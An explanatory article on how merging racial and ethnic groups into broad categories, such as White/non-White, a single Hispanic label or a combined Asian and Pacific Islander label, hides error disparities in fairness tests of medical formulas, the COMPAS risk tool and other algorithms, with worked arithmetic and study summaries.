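Many researchers don't choose the two-group comparison themselves, because it is the default in their software. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is a free toolkit, originally from IBM, for measuring and reducing bias in models. The race column in the Adult income data, which AIF360 can load, has five values, but by default the toolkit labels White people as privileged and groups everyone else as "Non-white" and unprivileged. An older function in the toolkit codes the same two groups as 1 for White and 0 for "Non-white".

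The newer function merges groups only in the protected attribute. The race column used to train the model keeps its five values unless the user asks for numeric data. The model can therefore treat Black, Asian and Indigenous people differently while the fairness test combines them into one group. Setting the option "binary_race" to false keeps all five groups separate in the test as well.

These settings are still current. The newest release of AIF360 on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, is version 0.6.1, which Safety CLI's *Aif360* page dates to 8 April 2024. AIF360's defaults also vary by function. For the COMPAS data, one function compares Caucasian defendants with everyone else, while another keeps all the groups and makes a Black/White version optional. The R package mlr3fairness (2023) includes a ready-made COMPAS task that keeps only Black and White defendants.

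Researchers can change the default, and nobody has counted how many papers inherited their groups from it. The setting still matters because the Adult dataset is so widely used. Simson and colleagues found that Adult was still the most popular dataset in fairness papers from two 2023 conferences, accounting for about a fifth of all dataset uses.

### Kidney function and the Black/non-Black formula

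In medicine, doctors for years used a formula that divided patients into two groups, Black and non-Black. The formula estimates how quickly the kidneys filter blood, based on the level of creatinine, a muscle waste product. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests slow filtering. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in non-Black participants with the same measured filtering rate. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, two widely used equations included a term for Black patients because of this difference. The 2009 version, CKD-EPI, multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159.

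For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives an estimate of about 63 if he is Black and 54 if he is not. Doctors generally treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the racial label alone could decide whether he met the threshold. An Asian, Indigenous or White man would get the same 54, because the equation used a single "non-Black" category for all of them.

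In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. As *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts, it worked for ten months and recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, published in 2021, with no race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

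Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate and Scr is the creatinine level. The constant κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The man in the example has a creatinine level above 0.9, so the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. The "max" term is about 0.59 and the age term is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of about 58, whatever his race.

That result lies between the two older ones. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, reports that the new equation tends to overestimate filtration slightly in non-Black people and underestimate it in Black people. The 2009 equation was more accurate for non-Black people. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine has continued to support the 2009 equation, without the separate values for Black patients.

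Researchers still compare Black and non-Black patients when they test equations for estimating kidney function that no longer include race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports results for these two groups. For equations that combine creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, the average bias was −1.8 units in both groups. The estimate for Black participants was less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −6.1 to 2.6, compared with −3.1 to −0.5 for non-Black participants. A 2026 review, *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, also judges the race-free equations partly by how much they narrow the difference between Black and non-Black people. Neither comparison can show whether the equations work equally well for Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous patients, because their results are averaged into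 the non-Black group. One likely reason researchers still use the two groups is habit, since the older equations required them to sort participants this way.

### A hospital algorithm and the case for two large groups

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Their main sample, from one large academic hospital, contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They explained that they compared two groups because they wanted to study one racial difference "of social and historical interest", and they acknowledged that this design prevented them from studying overlapping identities.

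The study assigned each patient to a group in a fixed order. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, even if they also identified as, for example, Hispanic. Of the rest, anyone who identified with another group, such as Hispanic, went into a separate category, and the remaining patients counted as White. This order kept Hispanic patients out of the White comparison group. Data on the other groups are in the supplementary materials.

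The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

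The algorithm did not use race. The bias arose because its developers chose to predict future medical costs as a measure of medical need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test based on costs would have shown almost no bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group with a model that predicted costs and 26.7 per cent with one that predicted chronic conditions.

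This is probably the best example of the value of a two-group study. Both groups were large enough for a detailed comparison at each level of risk, and the researchers found a cause that developers could fix. The same mechanism could harm any group that receives less care than it needs, but the main analysis was not designed to test whether it harmed Hispanic, Asian or Indigenous patients.

### Has practice changed since 2021?

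Simson and colleagues checked whether dataset use had changed by reviewing 2023 fairness papers from FAccT and ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before. Folktables, a group of datasets built from the American Community Survey, was the main newcomer and ranked second to Adult. They recorded which datasets and protected attributes researchers used but not how researchers coded race, so their results cannot show whether two-group comparisons had become rarer.

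Recent papers still use two-group comparisons, though these examples don't show how common the practice is. *Preparing for the bedside*, a 2024 paper on a model that predicts postpartum depression, compares White with non-White patients on the grounds that women of colour face greater barriers to care. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, a study of an AI assessment for Parkinson's disease, uses the same split and lists Black, Asian and Native Hawaiian people together as unprivileged. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) examines how a language model represents race internally. It focuses on Black patients, uses White patients as a contrast, and leaves other groups to future work.

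*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reviews a study of bowel-cancer surgery by Lucas and co-workers, who used the records of 112,077 patients to compare four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They applied the four-fifths rule, a screening test from US employment law that flags a model if one group's rate of favourable predictions is too far from another's. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for patients labelled "Other", who made up less than 6 per cent of the total. A test comparing only Black and White patients would have missed the failure, though the failure is hard to interpret because the "Other" label may include people whose race the hospital recorded wrongly or not at all.

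Some researchers working on language models now include more groups. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) covers White, Black and Asian people in its clinical analysis and explains that the only suitable dataset had too few people from other groups. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) uses six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, and two or more races. The researchers collected six language models' replies to library users and trained three classifiers per model to guess each user's group from the reply. If a model treated everyone alike, the classifiers should do no better than chance, or 16.67 per cent. Two of the 18 results were significantly above chance, by 1.93 and 1.37 percentage points, and the researchers found no compelling evidence of systematic differences. The study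 still combined Asian people with Pacific Islanders and had no MENA category.

In some fields, tests for racial bias of any kind are still rare. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent papers on models that predict heart disease or COVID-19 outcomes. The papers were found through a search in November 2023, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

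## What do tests limited to Black and White people miss about Hispanic people?

The data that made COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, famous included Hispanic defendants, but ProPublica's journalists and the tool's maker argued only about Black and White defendants. In 2019, a legal scholar examined the Hispanic defendants and found that COMPAS predicted reoffending less well for them than for everyone else. However, that finding is based on a small number of people and on ethnicity labels, which courts and police often get wrong.

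### The people ProPublica left out

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica journalists used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, because it used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. Scores run from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They searched criminal records for new charges within two years.

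The released two-year file has 7,214 rows. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime* breaks them down by race label: 3,696 Black defendants, 2,454 White, 637 Hispanic, 32 Asian, 18 Native American and 377 "Other". Larson and colleagues published the first two rows of the table below. The third row is the published totals minus the defendants in the first two.

| Group | People | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flagged people who reoffended |
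|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| White | 2,454 | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Everyone else | 1,064 | 18.8% | 58.1% | 55.7% |

Hispanic defendants make up 60 per cent of the last row. As a whole, this group had the fewest false positives and the most false negatives, so its results do not resemble those of Black defendants. In one of ProPublica's regressions, the pattern is similar for Hispanic defendants alone. They had about 35 per cent lower odds of a medium or high score than White defendants of the same sex, age group, criminal history, type of charge and later reoffending. Larson and colleagues published this coefficient but did not discuss it. On the separate score for violent reoffending, the difference was close to zero.

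The journalists took their method of comparing error rates from a 2006 study that did report on Hispanic people. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre tested a different risk tool on 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of White men and 25 per cent of Hispanic men.

### The company's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company judged COMPAS by its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The PPV was similar for Black and White defendants, at 63 and 59 per cent.

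Both sides had their figures right, but the two standards conflict. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then for every group

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

In the Broward file, the recidivism rate is 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Because of this difference, a tool with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups would have a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, unless it never flagged anyone wrongly or failed to flag anyone who went on to reoffend.

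Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica answered that the disparity was starker when it counted only high scores. Under that definition, COMPAS wrongly flagged 16 per cent of Black defendants and 5 per cent of White defendants.

The argument was always about Black and White defendants, and teaching materials have kept to those two groups. A demonstration for the fairness toolkit Responsibly compares 3,175 Black defendants with 2,103 White ones. The course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems* use a version of the file that omits the 1,064 people who are neither Black nor White.

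### A test of the Hispanic defendants

*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared Hispanic defendants in the ProPublica data with all non-Hispanic defendants. It used one sample of 6,172 people for reoffending of any kind and another of 4,020 for violent reoffending, both over two years. The Hispanic defendants had fewer prior offences and lower average scores. Their rate of reoffending was 20 per cent lower than the other defendants' rate, and their rate of violent reoffending was 41 per cent lower.

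Hamilton concludes that COMPAS "overpredicts" risk for Hispanic people, meaning that Hispanic defendants reoffend less often than their scores imply, not that they receive higher scores than other people. Among people with high scores for general reoffending, 57 per cent of Hispanic defendants reoffended, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Among those with medium scores for violence, the figures were 8 and 27 per cent. A judge who reads a high score the same way for everyone would overestimate the danger from a Hispanic defendant.

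The accuracy tests measured how well the scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Both COMPAS scales had significantly lower AUCs for Hispanic defendants. On average, Hispanic reoffenders scored only about one point higher than Hispanic non-reoffenders, while the gap among other defendants was at least two points.

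To test calibration, Hamilton fitted models that predicted reoffending from the score, from ethnicity and from the two combined. On the violence scale, Hispanic defendants reoffended less than other people with the same score (p = 0.04), so the scale overpredicted their risk. On the general scale, that difference was not significant (p = 0.38), but each extra point went with a smaller increase in the odds of reoffending for Hispanic defendants than for others (p = 0.015). Adding age, gender and prior counts to the models left the results much the same.

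Northpointe had defended COMPAS by arguing that a flag meant the same thing for Black and White defendants, but in Hamilton's comparison it meant something different for Hispanic defendants. Hamilton points out that COMPAS did worse at identifying Hispanic reoffenders on both sides' preferred measures, so nobody has to choose between them. At the stricter cut-off, it identified only 14 per cent of Hispanic reoffenders.

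### How firm is the result?

The study included few Hispanic defendants. ProPublica's counts for the general sample allow for roughly 500 to 550. Given their rate of reoffending, and that COMPAS gave high scores to 14 per cent of those who reoffended, probably fewer than 50 had high scores. The figure of 57 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It is probably lower than 75 per cent, but how much lower is unknown.

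The violence results are less reliable because few Hispanic people in the sample reoffended violently. The number was about 40 out of 385, if Hispanic people made up the same share of these smaller groups as of the two-year file. Hamilton reports that their rate of violent reoffending fell to zero at a score of 7, rose at 8 and 9, and fell back to zero at 10, and takes this as evidence that the scale does not work for Hispanic defendants. But with only about 40 violent reoffenders spread over ten scores, such a pattern could easily arise by chance.

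The comparison group is a bigger problem, because more than half of the non-Hispanic defendants were Black, and Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. Some of the gap between 57 and 75 per cent may therefore be a difference between Hispanic and Black defendants. Pooling groups with different rates of reoffending can also make a score look more accurate, because differences between the groups' scores then count towards its accuracy. In ProPublica's data, a measure similar to the AUC was 62.5 per cent for White defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants, but 63.6 per cent for all defendants together.

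The evidence that COMPAS works worse for Hispanic people is much weaker when they are compared only with White defendants. Larson and colleagues ran a survival model, which accounts for how long each person went without reoffending. High-scoring White defendants were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring ones. The published coefficients imply a ratio of 3.2 for Hispanic defendants, which was not significantly different from the ratio for White defendants. The ratio for Black defendants was 3.0. In the table above, the share of flagged people who reoffended was about three points lower in the last row than among White defendants, which is within the margin of error.

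Hamilton's comparison merged the Black and White groups that ProPublica had separated, and neither analysis fully compared all three groups. The data show that the Black/White figures are a poor guide to how COMPAS treats Hispanic defendants, but they don't show whether the tool is less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for White ones.

The cause is also uncertain. Hamilton thinks cultural differences that COMPAS does not measure are quite likely responsible, but the study did not test this explanation. Hamilton also notes that most risk tools have been tested on samples with too few people from minority groups. Records from one county could also miss new offences by people who moved away or were deported, which would make the scores look too high. Hamilton cites some evidence of a wider problem from validation studies of two federal risk tools. Each tool overpredicted or underpredicted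 reoffending by Hispanic people on at least a few outcomes. The studies do not discuss this finding.

### How often do courts and police misrecord Hispanic people?

All of these results depend on the sheriff's labels, which had "Hispanic" as an alternative to "Black" and "White". About a quarter of Broward County's residents were Hispanic in the 2010 census, but only 9 per cent of the defendants in the file have that label. Hispanic residents may have been arrested less often, or officers may have recorded many of them as White, and the file doesn't show which.

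The best evidence on misrecording comes from *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2024), by Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith. They linked court records from 2000 to 2019 in ten states, including Florida, to the same people's entries in the 2000 and 2010 censuses and in Social Security files. In those entries, the person or a relative had usually reported the person's race and ethnicity.

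| How the agency recorded people who were Hispanic in the linked data | Courts | Prisons (14 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% |
| White | 69% | 23% |
| Black | 10% | 7% |
| Another label | 5% | 4% |

In the linked data, 94 per cent of the people courts recorded as Hispanic were Hispanic, but so were about 16 per cent of the people courts recorded as White.

Part of the problem is that some agencies have no way to record Hispanic ethnicity. Finlay and colleagues also interviewed seven people who knew how justice agencies keep records. A person's recorded race or ethnicity usually comes from the arresting officer's report, which then passes to the jail, the prosecutor and the court. Court staff have little use for this information, and correcting it means extra paperwork. Prosecutors may also hesitate to contradict the police report, because the defence could argue that officers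 had identified the wrong person. Prisons record ethnicity better, partly because staff use race and ethnicity to keep rival gangs apart. Seven interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, but the accounts are consistent with the gap between the court and prison figures.

Mistakes in linking the records are unlikely to explain the mismatch. The two sources agreed on sex for more than 98 per cent of people. Medicaid records, in which applicants or their families report race, matched the census-based data on race and ethnicity in 91 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for court records. Where the linked sources disagreed and no answer was the most common, the researchers counted the person as Hispanic if any source did, which may exaggerate the problem slightly. They also could not link many undocumented immigrants, who are disproportionately Hispanic.

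In Florida, the agencies recorded only a minority of Hispanic defendants and prisoners as Hispanic. The Miami Herald's *Hidden bias* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by matching common Hispanic surnames to the state's prison database. It found at least 40,000 possibly Hispanic people listed as White, about a tenth of everyone in the database. Surnames are an imperfect guide, and the newspaper presents the number as an estimate. Angel Sanchez, a former prisoner with a Cuban father and a Venezuelan mother, told the newspaper that prison officials had listed him as White and refused his repeated requests to change it.

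### What misrecording does to the Black/White gap

A criminologist told the Miami Herald that these errors would "deflate the estimates of racial bias". That is true only if the system treats Hispanic people worse than White people. Let b, w and h be the true false positive rates for Black, White and Hispanic people, and let s be the share of people recorded as White who are in fact Hispanic. If the Black column is correct, then

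measured gap = (b − w) − s(h − w)

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40 per cent of Black people who do not reoffend and 20 per cent of White people who do not, a true gap of 20 points. Of the 1,000 non-reoffenders the file lists as White, 160 are Hispanic, the same share as in the court records.

| True Hispanic rate | People wrongly flagged in the "White" column | Measured White rate | Measured Black/White gap |
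|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 White + 80 Hispanic | 24.8% | 15.2 points |
| 20% | 168 White + 32 Hispanic | 20.0% | 20.0 points |
| 10% | 168 White + 16 Hispanic | 18.4% | 21.6 points |

Misrecording hides almost a quarter of Black defendants' disadvantage in the first row and exaggerates that disadvantage in the last row. A researcher who sees only the two columns cannot tell which has happened.

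ProPublica's main finding appears to hold under the same formula. If 16 per cent of the Broward defendants recorded as White were Hispanic, and COMPAS wrongly flagged them at the same rate as the omitted groups (18.8 per cent), the true White rate would be 24.3 per cent instead of 23.5. The gap between Black and White defendants would shrink by less than one percentage point.

Misrecording is a more serious problem for Hamilton's study. A few hundred misrecorded Hispanic people would hardly change the average for more than 5,000 non-Hispanic defendants, but the Hispanic people whom officers labelled Hispanic may differ from those they labelled White. Officers may have relied on an accent, a surname or skin colour. Hamilton's results describe the people the sheriff's office regarded as Hispanic, who may not be typical of Hispanic defendants in the county.

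An officer's impression is still the right thing to measure for some questions, because officials act on the race they perceive. *Perception of Latinos' race impacts crime sentences, study finds* (Axios, 2023) reports on research into people who served time in Oregon's state prisons between 2005 and 2018. The research found that stereotypes about Latinos affected how the justice system treated them. A researcher who had both the officials' label and people's own answers could check whether a tool makes different errors about people whom officials misidentify.

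### What a single Hispanic category hides

Even a correct Hispanic label groups together people who are treated very differently. Mickel notes that darker-skinned Latinos face anti-Black discrimination from both White people and other Latinos. If a dataset has only a "Latinx" label, nobody can check whether it includes darker-skinned Latinos or whether a model works for them.

Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 Hispanic people who did not reoffend, 100 of whom are Black. It wrongly flags 40 of the 100 Black Hispanic people and 135 of the other 900. The overall Hispanic false positive rate is 17.5 per cent, which looks better than the White rate of 20 per cent in the example above. But the rate for Black Hispanic people is 40 per cent, the same as for other Black people.

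Many police records make that calculation impossible. According to Latin Times, a 2023 study by Nancy Rodriguez examined arrest and detention data from 14 cities and found that only 30 per cent of the records listed Latino ethnicity separately from race. The rest listed Latino as an alternative to Black or White.

Researchers who have both pieces of information still have to decide how to classify people who identify as both Black and Hispanic. The hospital study in the previous section counted such patients as Black, while Finlay and colleagues count such people as Hispanic. Either rule can be reasonable, but neither gives Afro-Latinos a separate result, and switching from one rule to the other can change the error rates for both Black and Hispanic people. Courts recorded 10 per cent of Hispanic defendants as Black, but that figure is not a reliable count of Afro-Latinos, because officers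 may have misjudged some of those defendants and recorded other Afro-Latinos as White or Hispanic.

Indigenous Latinos are even harder to find. The federal definition of American Indian or Alaska Native includes the original peoples of Central and South America, so a Maya immigrant from Guatemala can belong to both that category and the Hispanic one. But in the court data, fewer than 1 per cent of Hispanic defendants were labelled American Indian or Alaska Native. Racial categories also don't show language, and some Indigenous immigrants speak a language such as K'iche' or Mixtec better than Spanish. A company that tests a chatbot or translation tool only in English and Spanish could report good results for Hispanic users without learning whether it works for these immigrants.

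## What does a single "Asian" label hide?

The Asian category covers more than 40 ethnic groups in the United States, and many researchers also put Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders in it, although federal standards have separated them since 1997. Studies of medical risk scores have found that error rates differ considerably among these groups. Other researchers count Asian people with White people because Asian people's average income and education are high, so the tests produce no separate Asian result.

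### The arithmetic of merging

When an evaluator merges several groups, the merged error rate is the average of their separate rates, weighted by the number of relevant people in each:

merged rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here r is a group's error rate and n is the number of its members who could suffer that type of error.

Suppose a hospital uses a system to find patients who need extra care, and its records put two groups under one "Asian" label.

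| Group | People who need care | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger subgroup | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Smaller subgroup | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Merged "Asian" group | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

If the comparison group's rate is 12 per cent, the test finds a gap of one percentage point and the system will probably pass, even though it misses 40 of the 100 people in the smaller subgroup who need care. That subgroup raises the merged rate by its share of the people in the merged group who need care times the difference between the two subgroups' rates, which is 0.1 × 30, or 3 points. If its share were 1 per cent, it would raise the merged rate by 0.3 points, which is too little to notice.

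A group's weight in a merged error rate can differ from its share of the population. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found diabetes to be nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. If a diabetes model were tested on equal numbers of each, Indian patients would have almost two-thirds of the weight in the merged false negative rate but less than half in the merged false positive rate.

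An evaluator who has only the merged rate can't calculate the rate for each subgroup. In the example, the 130 missed patients could include all 100 people in the smaller subgroup or none of them, so its false negative rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The larger subgroup's rate must lie between 3.3 and 14.4 per cent. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) applies the same reasoning to diabetes in 25,500 Asian adults from a US health survey and also finds wide bounds. The survey recorded subgroups, so these bounds can be compared with the true rates, which are 11.2 per cent for Asian Indian respondents and 8.4 per cent for "other Asian" respondents. Without such records, a researcher can narrow the bounds only by adding assumptions, for example that each subgroup's rate falls within the range seen in other racial groups.

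### Twenty-six groups in a Boston emergency department

Movva and colleagues tested how much broad labels hide. Most US health records contain only a broad racial category, but Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston let patients choose either a broad label such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". The team took about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 adults and sorted the patients into four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 narrower ones. They treated patients who gave only a broad label as a narrow group of their own.

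The team examined five risk scores. Two were existing formulas, NEWS and CART, which use vital signs and sometimes age to identify patients in danger. The other three were simple machine-learning models trained on 64 features, including age, symptoms and medical history. Each of these models predicted one outcome: admission to hospital (about 45 per cent of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6 per cent), or a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3 per cent).

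The four metrics were the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. The AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them across all cut-offs. For the trained models, the team repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different random splits of the data and corrected the significance tests for 312 comparisons.

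Results for Korean and Southeast Asian patients often differed from those for Asian patients overall. The study counted Brazilian patients as White, following census guidelines, but AUPRCs were significantly lower for them than for White patients overall on all three outcomes. The model did worse at predicting admission for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients.

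For each outcome and metric, the team then compared the standard deviation across the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation across the granular groups within each coarse group. The variation inside the coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations, sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier estimates, which could produce this pattern by chance, so the team repeated the comparison with the coarse groups cut down to the average size of the granular ones. The same combinations still showed more variation inside the coarse groups, although the estimates became less certain.

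For admission and critical outcomes, none of the four metrics correlated significantly with the number of patients in a group. How often a group experienced the outcome mattered more. For example, Brazilian patients were admitted to hospital less often than White patients overall, and the model missed a larger share of those who were admitted and wrongly flagged a smaller share of those who were not. In patients' medical histories, hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common in Indian patients as in other Asian patients, and one diagnosis of alcohol abuse was 3.5 times as common in Korean patients. The severity score that nurses assign on arrival also predicted critical outcomes differently across the granular groups within three of the four coarse groups, including the Asian one.

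AUPRC tends to be lower where an outcome is rarer, even for random guesses, so a low AUPRC for Brazilian patients is weak evidence that the model is worse at distinguishing those who will have the outcome from those who won't. AUC doesn't depend on the outcome rate in this way. In predicting admission, no Asian subgroup's AUC differed significantly from that of Asian patients overall, although some subgroups' false positive and false negative rates did. The model may rank patients about equally well within each subgroup and still have different error rates, because it applies one cut-off to groups with different rates of admission. This doesn't help the patients it misses, but a developer might fix the problem by changing the cut-off instead of the model.

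All the study's data came from one Boston hospital, so the pattern for Korean patients there may not hold in Los Angeles. Of about 11,200 Asian patients, 4,997 gave only the coarse label, and "Southeast Asian" also combines several groups. The study included 774 visits by Korean patients, which at the overall rate would mean about 23 returns within 72 hours. The study is therefore better evidence that coarse labels hide differences than of how large the difference is for any one group.

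### Do finer labels make a fairer model?

If broad labels hide errors in testing, that seems a reason to train models with the finest labels available. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tried this in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, using Californian records from the American Community Survey. They trained an ordinary neural network, and models using five methods designed to improve fairness, to predict either a person's income or whether their commute takes more than 20 minutes.

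The researchers trained each method on the same people under three labelling schemes. The first put all Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, the second separated Asian people from Pacific Islanders, and the third used more than ten labels, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The training data also included Black and White people. Under all three schemes, the researchers measured fairness as the largest difference in true positive rate between any two of the ten or more narrow groups. The true positive rate is normally one minus the false negative rate, but here it was the average probability of "yes" that the model gave to people whose true outcome was yes.

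The finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. On the travel-time task, the smallest gap between the narrow groups, only 3 percentage points, came from a method trained with two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns a separate pattern for a small group may overfit, or fit the quirks of the few people from that group in its training data. Some groups may also be similar enough for the model to learn more from their combined records. The best scheme varied with the method and the task, and the researchers could not predict it in advance.

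They therefore recommend choosing training labels by experiment but testing on the narrowest groups available. Methods that adjust a finished model, such as by setting a cut-off for each group, are less prone to overfitting because they fit only one or two numbers per group. The experiment left out any Asian or Pacific Islander group with fewer than 300 people in the data, so it does not show what happens to the smallest groups, which need other methods.

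### Why Pacific Islanders disappear

Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are usually a small part of any combined category, so the weighted average is close to the Asian figure whatever their own result. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that average can be. The study tested formulas that the American Heart Association published in 2023, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Doctors can use the estimates to decide who needs preventive treatment.

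The team followed 542,848 members of a Southern California health system for up to ten years and divided the average predicted risk by the observed risk. The formula overestimates risk when this ratio is above 1 and underestimates it when the ratio is below 1.

| Group | Adults | Basic formula | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
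| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The basic formula overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders, who had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of the three broad groups after adjustment for age and sex. Pacific Islanders had 416 of the 4,551 cardiovascular events in the two groups combined. Weighting the two groups' ratios by events gives a merged ratio of about 1.15, and doctors who relied on it would treat Pacific Islanders' risk estimates as too high.

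Merging would also make the formula that is less accurate for Pacific Islanders look like the better one. The fuller version adds blood sugar, a kidney test and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. It moves the merged ratio from about 1.15 to 0.94, closer to the ideal of 1, but moves the ratio for Pacific Islanders alone further away, from 0.86 to 0.74.

The exact ratios are uncertain because most people in the study had no result for the blood sugar or kidney test. The team also counted the roughly 30 per cent with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers, which would lower the predicted risk of any smokers among them. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same formulas in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a study of 361,778 patients in Northern California. They judged the formulas accurate across diverse populations,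 but predicted risk exceeded observed risk in every Asian subgroup, by 23 per cent for Japanese patients and 54 per cent for Chinese patients. The two studies agree that the formulas overestimate risk for Asian adults, but not on which subgroup fares worst. Yan and colleagues could not check the result for Pacific Islanders because they had grouped them with American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial patients as "other".

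Researchers can therefore separate Pacific Islanders from Asian people and still not report separate results for them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a paper about reporting results by subgroup, also combines them with American Indians and Alaska Natives as "Other" in its census experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to lending. A table from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, lists mortgage costs for about 224,000 Asian and 8,400 Pacific Islander borrowers. Weighted by the number of borrowers, the average interest rate was 3.10 per cent for the Asian groups, 3.25 per cent for the Pacific Islander groups and 3.11 per cent for all of them combined. Native Hawaiian borrowers had smaller loans than Asian Indian borrowers but paid more in loan costs, an average of $8,205 compared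 with $5,274. These averages do not account for credit scores or the type of loan, so they cannot show whether lenders treated similar borrowers differently.

Axios (2021) reported research finding that over 30 per cent of federal data sources still had no separate data on Pacific Islanders two decades after the 1997 rule. Limited data also prevented the government from estimating the group's life expectancy for 2023, according to the federal Office of Minority Health's *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander Health*.

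Where separate figures exist for Pacific Islanders, they often differ sharply from Asian averages. Nguyen (2022), in *Disaggregating Asian American and Pacific Islander Health Data*, reports that one in four Pacific Islander adults had trouble paying medical bills, compared with 9 per cent of Asian American and 16 per cent of White adults. According to American Cancer Society figures in The ASCO Post's *ACS Publishes Report on Cancers* (2026), breast cancer incidence is 27 per cent higher among Native Hawaiian women than among White women. These figures measure health and finances, not model errors. But in the Boston study, differences in outcome rates went along with differences in errors, so the figures are a good reason to test models on Pacific Islanders separately.

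### When high averages remove Asian people from the test

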